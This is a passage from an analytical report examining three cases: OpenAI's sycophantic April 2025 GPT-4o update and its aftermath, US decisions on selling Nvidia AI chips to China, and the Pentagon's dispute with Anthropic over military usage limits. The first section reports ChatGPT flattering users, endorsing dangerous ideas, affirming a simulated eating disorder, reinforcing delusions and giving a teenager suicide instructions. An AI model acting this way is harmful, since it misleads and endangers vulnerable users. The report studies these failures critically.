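An A/B test that measures whether people like a model is a poor way to detect flattery, because flattery pleases people. If anything, it would have improved HH's score. The test also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had pushed the model towards flattery in training, so it repeated the bias that OpenAI needed to detect. The test was also short, and someone may enjoy a week of constant agreement but be worse off after three months of it.

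Serious harm would have been hard to see for another reason, which is that it is rare. Suppose that in a given week 0.07 per cent of users show signs of a mental-health emergency with the old version, and that a new version raises this to 0.10 per cent. Among 500 million users that would be 150,000 more people. To find out how large a test would need to be, let *p₁* and *p₂* be the two rates. With the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of users needed in each arm is roughly

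*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

which comes to about 148,000. At that size one would expect about 104 cases with the old version and 148 with the new one. With only 10,000 users in each arm, the expected counts are 7 and 10, and a real difference would reach significance about one time in nine.

The calculation assumes that someone can recognise every case without error. Automated detection of rare conditions also produces false alarms, which make the test less sensitive. The table adds one version of the calculation in which the detector wrongly flags another 0.07 per cent of users in each arm, and another for flattery itself. All rates are illustrative.

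| What the test counts | Old version | New version | Needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in crisis, perfect detection | 0.07% | 0.10% | about 148,000 users |
| Users in crisis, with false alarms | 0.14% | 0.17% | about 270,000 users |
| Flattering replies | 10% | 15% | about 680 replies |

OpenAI could have found 300,000 people for a test, since that is well under a tenth of a per cent of its users, but nobody there was counting crises. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for psychological distress. A larger A/B test with the same measures would only have shown more precisely that people liked HH. Waiting for a count of crises is also unpleasant, because on the figures above, about 44 extra people in the test group would have had one before the statisticians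 could be confident of the cause.

Counting flattering replies is far easier, and staff can do it before any user sees the model. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI also had a written standard to test against. Its Model Spec, the document on how its models should behave, told the assistant not to flatter users or "agree with them all the time", as Fortune noted when the update went wrong.

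The company had other warnings. In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. OpenAI had also worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use it more, so this does not prove that heavy use is harmful, but it gave OpenAI reason to be careful about treating a rise in daily visits as good news.

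Concern about emotional dependence went back to 2020, when OpenAI staff argued over whether to give Replika, an app for creating chatbot companions, access to the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users from chatbots trained to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen," though she was not speaking of HH in particular. In terms of situation awareness, most of the relevant facts had reached somebody at the company, but the people approving the update did not put them together.

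### A retreat to another flattering version

Users noticed the flattery at once. One user jokingly asked ChatGPT about a café selling soggy cereal, and it replied that the idea had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives an example from Bloomberg in which another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied.

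OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April accepted that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began moving all users back to an earlier version, which took about a day. HH was the default for roughly four days.

OpenAI rolled the update back quickly, which it could do because it controlled the servers. But the version it returned to, a March release known as GG, was also sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI told the public that GG had "more balanced behavior", which was true only compared with HH.

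The second decision probably mattered more than the first. HH was in general use for days, while GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default until August. By late April, OpenAI also knew what the fault was and that users were upset. It may have had good reasons for keeping GG, since people relied on the model for work, but it didn't explain them in either post-mortem.

### What followed from April and what plaintiffs allege about GPT-4o

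OpenAI first published figures on distress among its users in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that in a given week 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people fall into more than one group. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two.

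These figures describe the state of users, not harm that ChatGPT caused, and any service with 800 million users will have many who are ill or suicidal. They also date from six months after the update, when a different model was the default. OpenAI had no such count for April, so nobody can say whether HH changed the numbers.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries instead looked for individual cases, and found nearly 50 people who had a mental-health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group, has compiled 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and attributes most to GPT-4o, according to *Inside OpenAI’s Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by To Vima. These collections show that such crises occur, but cannot show how often, or how many would have happened anyway.

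The best-known case did not involve HH. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025. It sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and, in its last messages, gave him instructions for a noose. He died on 11 April, two weeks before the update. His parents sued in August. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility, saying ChatGPT had encouraged him to seek help. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations.

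More suits followed, and in February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve of them (the Journal counted thirteen). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, written from the plaintiffs' side, describes the suits as arising from GPT-4o as a product, a much wider claim than one limited to the four days in April.

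Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were not. The states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. That would be hard to reconcile with what is known about HH, the April 2025 update, since OpenAI's own standards forbade flattery and the company withdrew the update quickly. The states' case looks stronger for the months that followed, when OpenAI kept a model that its chief executive had called too flattering.

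Little is firmly established about the April update itself. It made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic, and when users tested it, it endorsed foolish and sometimes dangerous ideas. It very likely worsened some existing delusions while it was live, though there is no published measurement of this. There is better evidence that GPT-4o in general handled vulnerable people badly. Clinicians recruited by OpenAI compared replies in difficult conversations and judged that the October 2025 version of its successor, GPT-5, gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o.

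Some users say GPT-4o helped them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, says it talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April 2025. OpenAI tried to retire the model that August, when GPT-5 came out, but restored it for paying customers after an outcry. In October Altman said publicly that the model was harming some users, but promised to keep it available to adults for the time being.

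OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that newer models had taken on its warmth and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that the company was also removing the model because it had found its potential for harm hard to contain. Outside developers could still build on GPT-4o after it left ChatGPT.

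### Whether the new launch rules held

In May 2025, OpenAI concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to consider blocking a release over a model's behaviour, including its personality and honesty, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even minor updates, along with their known limitations.

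OpenAI has kept its promise to measure sycophancy. It scored GPT-5's answers for flattery and used the scores in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main version (lower is better). In early live tests, sycophantic replies became 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users.

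When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it was still developing tests for emotional dependence and mental distress. It finished a set by October and ran it on the August model, which met the company's standard in only 27 per cent of difficult mental-health conversations and 50 per cent of difficult conversations about emotional reliance. An updated GPT-5 scored 92 and 97 per cent. OpenAI had picked hard examples, so the low scores do not describe ordinary use, but they show that three months after the post-mortem it had again launched a model without a test for a serious weakness.

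OpenAI then added both subjects to its standard tests for new models. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.2 did better on both, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results on emotional reliance among users under 18. By then the company also required a model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. It has since held back a model because of behaviour other than flattery.

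It is harder to tell whether OpenAI would now give up a popular version because testers disliked it. In October 2025 Turley warned staff of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. In December Altman ordered "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT. Schechner and colleagues report that these signals included the one-click ratings behind GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI believed by then that it had dealt with the worst effects, and its flattery scores give that belief some support. But its system cards cover the models it releases, so outsiders rarely learn which versions it rejected or why.

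## The United States reopens the sale of advanced AI chips to China, 2025 and 2026

A government cannot take back exported chips the way OpenAI withdrew its ChatGPT update. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, from selling its H20 chip to China. It lifted the ban that summer, and in December it approved sales of the H200, which is more than six times as powerful. Companies need tens of thousands of such chips to train a frontier model, and China cannot yet make enough good ones.

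### How the United States controls a chip

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the government to require a licence for exporting listed goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, keeps the list and decides on applications. Its rules also set the default approach to reviewing them. Under a "presumption of denial", officials almost always refuse the licence, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each application on its merits.

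The departments of State, Defense and Energy also review applications. If they disagree with Commerce, they can appeal to a series of committees and finally to the president. Congress has no vote on individual licences, and the Bureau can change its rules without consulting the public. In June 2026 officials applied export controls to an AI model rather than a chip.

The Biden administration introduced the controls on AI chips in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cited China's use of advanced computing for weapons design, military planning and surveillance, and set a presumption of denial for export licences. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and a year later the Commerce Department banned those as well.

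The main measure of a chip is its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* lists the control thresholds as 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600, combined with limits on performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia designed the H20 to have a TPP of about 2,370.

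| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 36,000 | 8,000 |

Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can fetch data. It matters most when a finished model is answering questions, so the H20 is better at running models than its TPP suggests. In January 2026 Nvidia said that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, was in production.

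### From a ban to a 15 per cent cut

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, largely for inventory it could no longer sell. The Commerce Department said it was acting on the president's directive to protect national and economic security. Little is publicly known about who argued for the licence requirement.

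Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in July 2025, and within days Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences to resume selling its H20 chip in China. In August the company agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 per cent and that Huang had persuaded him to accept less. The arrangement was legally doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging a fee for a licence application.

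The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, describes an administration with too few people who could have assessed the deal. The National Security Council, which had driven chip policy under Biden, had lost much of its expertise, and specialists were leaving the Commerce Department. "Imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists," one former official said. Huang could bypass the remaining officials and deal directly with the president.

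Some of the strongest objections came from former officials, who no longer had a say in the decision. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, joined other former officials and experts in a letter urging Commerce to restore the ban. Liza Tobin, who had handled China policy at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, told The Wire China that Washington had "just handed China the key" to its biggest constraint in AI. The administration has published no assessment of what the H20 would do for Chinese AI.

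### Trump refuses one chip and approves another

Huang also wanted to sell chips from the Blackwell generation. Trump was ready to offer them to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in return for relief from China's block on rare-earth exports, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Trump’s deal offering top Nvidia chips to China was nixed* (Keegan). His officials dissuaded him, according to *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia’s push to export AI chips to China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025). Shortly before the two leaders met in South Korea on 30 October, the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and other top officials told Trump that the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's AI data centres. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also opposed the sales. Trump did not raise the subject with Xi.

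Within weeks officials were discussing the H200, an older chip that the controls also barred. In late November Lutnick said that Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers" and would decide himself, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025). Huang met Trump again on 3 December. Lutnick told CNBC that the two had met more than a dozen times about the H200 before the decision, according to Gill's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Spoke To Trump*. On 8 December Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could ship the chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent. He said he had told Xi, who "responded positively".

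This time officials analysed options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market to overwhelm Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. A person familiar with the deliberations, quoted in Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), said Trump concluded that the risk was lower because Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance. The Huawei system used for comparison was the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips. According to Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei*, aides wanted to keep American buyers about 18 months ahead.

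It is less clear who inside the administration opposed selling the H200. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a bipartisan group in Congress had expressed major reservations days earlier, but the group had no power to stop the sale.

### The rule and the licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The MI325X, made by Nvidia's American competitor AMD, falls just below both limits. That suggests officials set the limits to fit two existing products rather than to match a level of computing power they had judged safe.

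Exporters must show that Chinese orders will not delay American ones, and shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. Buyers must screen their own customers. An independent laboratory must also test samples in the United States before export. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so this rule requires them to enter the United States first, which helps the government collect its 25 per cent share as an import tariff instead of an export tax.

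The rule left much to the discretion of the officials handling applications. According to unnamed sources who spoke to the news site The Information, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, pressed staff to speed up approvals and in some cases told them to approve exports over other departments' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*). Nvidia, however, said the process had taken more than half a year and involved strict conditions.

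By 11 May 2026 the Bureau had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) takes these totals from a House Foreign Affairs Committee report. The totals include 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon has identified both companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

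### Beijing decides how many arrive

The Chinese government could still stop its companies from buying chips that Washington allowed Nvidia to sell. It had already discouraged them from using the H20. In the summer of 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October. Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025) reported Huang as saying that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent in 2022 to virtually zero.

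The H200 met similar resistance. Four days after Trump's announcement, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who had backed the policy, said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips," and was unsure the plan would work, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February, and in July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

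In August Beijing began letting some H200 chips in, case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), Chinese companies had to keep most of their American-approved allowance outside the mainland. That condition makes sense for a government that wants its AI companies to have computing power and its chip makers to have customers, because a company can use a data centre in Malaysia without taking an order away from Huawei at home.

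Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter it reported in November, then said it had stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). Huang had resigned that month after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Huang returned after 11 days, and *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026) describes the questioning he then faced in Congress.

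On 16 November the administration restricted remote access to advanced chips. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries need additional licences. Bills in the Senate would go further, for example by letting Congress review licences (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks the existing rules are enough if officials enforce them. As of early December 2026, the January rule still permits H200 sales to China, but Nvidia has chosen to stop them.

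### What the sales could do to the American lead

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that supports the controls, estimated in December 2025 that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from AI chips made in 2026 if China received no American chips, legally or by smuggling. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide because they depend on how much China buys and on how far developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips do very fast and H200s do not support.

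Sales were never unrestricted, so we can redo the sum with the volumes that companies requested, officials approved and Nvidia sold. We assume that American buyers add the equivalent of 5 million B200s in a year and that Chinese manufacturers add 200,000, roughly the equivalent of the 600,000 910C chips that Huawei reportedly plans to make in 2026. One H200 has about 0.44 times the TPP of a B200.

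| American chips that reach Chinese companies | China's total for the year, in B200s | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 25 to 1 |
| 80,000 (about $2.4 billion at $30,000 each) | 235,000 | 21 to 1 |
| 879,868 (all those approved by May) | 587,000 | 8.5 to 1 |
| 3.4 million (all those requested) | 1.7 million | 3 to 1 |

These figures are illustrative. They count the AMD chips as H200s and exclude smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips that either country already owned. The American total is a guess, but changing it would change all four ratios proportionally. On these assumptions, the sales Nvidia reported for one quarter hardly affect the lead, while the approved volume would cut it by about two-thirds. Most of the difference between those outcomes was due to the Chinese government's reluctance rather than any US limit.

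National totals also don't determine who builds the best model. A company that used 100,000 H200s for a single training run could attempt a very ambitious model even if its country was far behind overall.

### The arguments for and against selling

Supporters of the sales argue that if Chinese developers cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they will write for Huawei's, which will improve Huawei's software until the company can sell a complete alternative around the world. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving to another chip is slow and expensive. Supporters also say that sales bring in money for research. China accounted for 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and Huang has put the market there at $50 billion. Trump argued that the H200 sales would also support American jobs.

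Critics reply that Chinese AI companies lack computing power more than anything else. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Tobin worried that the sales would help China get by until it could make enough chips of its own. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and his Bureau later approved the sale of more than four times as many American chips.

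The argument about research money is weak while demand exceeds supply. Nvidia has been able to sell nearly everything it can make, so other customers would buy most of the chips that China didn't. The January rule's protections for American customers would be unnecessary if chips were plentiful. The argument about dependence is better, but it holds only if China becomes dependent, and Beijing appears to have no intention of letting that happen. If Beijing admits only enough Nvidia chips to fill gaps while it subsidises Huawei, Chinese companies gain computing power and Huawei keeps its market.

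The critics' case has a weakness too, because the ban gave China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, and nobody can show how much of Huawei's progress would have happened anyway. Gina Raimondo, who enforced the controls as Biden's commerce secretary, called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". She may be right over twenty years, but the controls could still hold China back over the next three, which many people in AI think matter most.

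### Trade policy or a choice about who builds the most powerful AI

The H20 reversal looks mostly like trade policy. The administration allowed the sales in return for a share of the revenue, during wider negotiations with China, and the president haggled over the percentage. His readiness to offer Blackwell chips for rare earths fits the same pattern, as does his explanation in November 2026 of why Commerce had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed. He suggested that Lutnick might have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

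The H200 decision is harder to classify. Officials studied a rival's hardware, aimed for a lead measured in months and kept Blackwell back, and the rule refers to American leadership in AI. Greer said that chip controls did not come up at the summit in Beijing in May 2026. This suggests that officials were thinking about technology as well as trade, but mainly about which country's chips would dominate the market. The performance of Huawei's best system shows what one Chinese data centre can do, but to judge who will build the most powerful AI, officials also needed to know how many such systems Huawei could make, how many H200s would reach China, and what a Chinese laboratory could train with them. No government assessment of these questions from before 8 December has become public.

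Trump must have known the security argument. Rubio had made it to him in October, citing China's AI data centres, and it was enough to stop the sale of a better chip. Less than six weeks later Trump approved sales of the H200, which raised a milder form of the same concern, after hearing that Huawei's systems were already comparable.

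## The Pentagon and Anthropic dispute who sets the limits on military use, early 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to limit what the Pentagon could do with the Claude models it had bought. The company's terms barred two uses, but the Pentagon wanted the only limit to be the law, as its own officials read it. Anthropic sued, and the government had to produce its emails and memos. Judge Rita Lin drew on them in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which gives an unusually full account of the decisions on both sides.

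### Two exceptions and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for military customers was looser than the public one and even permitted offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could not see what the military asked Claude and could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it. The Pentagon had found no security problem with the arrangement. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

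That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked for a new term that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two exceptions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary (now called the secretary of war), ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

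Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email for three months. Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

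On Thursday Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest wording had "made virtually no progress" on the two exceptions, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). In his public refusal, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

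More than an hour before the deadline on Friday, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that already relied on it, like the Pentagon, up to six months. Hegseth followed with a post accusing the company of "arrogance and betrayal". He announced the designation and forbade anyone who does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Late that night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

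Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael, whose memo had recommended treating Anthropic as a hostile party, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### What OpenAI accepted

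Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* described OpenAI's terms as the same two conditions Anthropic had insisted on, but the wording OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) differs from Anthropic's.

| | Terms Anthropic wanted to keep | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most military and intelligence uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes", with limits tied largely to existing law and policy |
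| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance, even where the law allows it | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with today's models | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, OpenAI's own filters, and security-cleared staff |

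The two positions on surveillance ended up fairly close. OpenAI's first text ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on 2 March that covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial brokers, the practice that most worried Amodei. They also agreed that intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate contract.

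The gap on weapons is wider. OpenAI's clause prohibits nothing where neither law nor Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, but in the published text only the directive on autonomous weapons has a date. OpenAI also relies on keeping its models in the cloud. That rules out a model on board a drone with no connection, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a connected drone.

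OpenAI obtained more technical control than Anthropic had ever had. It runs and updates the filters around its models, and its engineers can watch for breaches. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war, though Anthropic had no technical means of doing so. The Pentagon then accepted a supplier that keeps control of part of its system while the military uses it. Perhaps officials objected less to a company being able to interfere than to it claiming a right to refuse.

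Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff, as Goldman (2026) reported in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the government to offer every AI company the same terms.

### What the designation does in law

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the first in 2010, fearing that a global technology industry would leave military networks open to attack. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. It lets the secretary bar a supplier from such systems, as a contractor or subcontractor, but only after finding in writing that no less drastic measure would work. It does not let the secretary exclude a company from other agencies, or forbid defence contractors to do unrelated business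 with it, as Hegseth's post had done.

The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk as coming from "any person". Amodei said the government had reserved the label for adversaries of the United States and had never applied it to an American company. Russia's Kaspersky Lab and China's Huawei, the best-known foreign suppliers that Washington has shut out, lost their federal business mainly under other laws, in which Congress named them.

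Anthropic had to sue twice because only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under the 2018 law. In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as saying that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Michael called the decision "a disgrace".

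In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". By the time of the ruling, the government had largely dropped Michael's suggestion of a back door into Claude. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, but said it could not trust Anthropic.

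The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime procurement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two to one. The majority held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been concerned with deceptive and subversive acts, and that the majority's reading would make a risk of any contractor that can enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

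CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes Henderson's objection, which is hard to answer. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court, but it is also concerned for Anthropic's rivals. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its filters, and a future secretary who disliked them could apply the same reasoning to OpenAI.

The courts reached conflicting rulings partly because the two laws are worded differently, though they also disagreed about the Constitution. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In late November, the petition was still pending and the Pentagon's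 exclusion of Claude was still in effect, although Lin had found the wider ban unlawful.

### Whether a supplier should have a say

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed a brief supporting the government. It argued that decisions about the conduct of war must remain with officials who answer to the president and the public. A supplier that can withhold a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Michael gave the example of a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that it would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond one of the two limits. Anthropic was offering to make exceptions, but a commander under attack would hardly have time to get a company's permission.

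The military also depended on Claude by then. Goldman cites a Washington Post report that the military used Maven, a targeting system built by the software company Palantir that incorporates Claude, to identify and rank targets in Iran. It would also need newer models from Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said at the May hearing that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

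Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that Anthropic knew how its own models fail and that today's models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets on their own. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them, but it had not accepted. His case on surveillance rested on what the law already allows. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude lawfully would therefore not rule out the surveillance he feared.

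Anthropic's argument about weapons is easier to accept than its argument about surveillance. Manufacturers routinely decline to supply products for uses they consider unsafe, and a model's maker knows things about it that the buyer does not. On surveillance, Anthropic was in effect saying that Congress had left a gap in the law and that Anthropic would fill it for its own product. Elected officials have some reason to resent that. But a refusal to sell leaves them free to use another company's model for anything the law allows, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

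The government's argument justifies a decision to stop buying Claude, which Lin never questioned. It is a much weaker justification for banning unrelated business between Anthropic and every defence contractor. The case would be harder if all the leading companies refused the same use, because there are so few of them that their shared policy would bind the military in practice without anybody having voted for it. The Pentagon avoided that situation through OpenAI's agreement. Anthropic could set the terms on which it supplied Claude, but its refusal never left the military without a frontier model.

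### Two views of the danger

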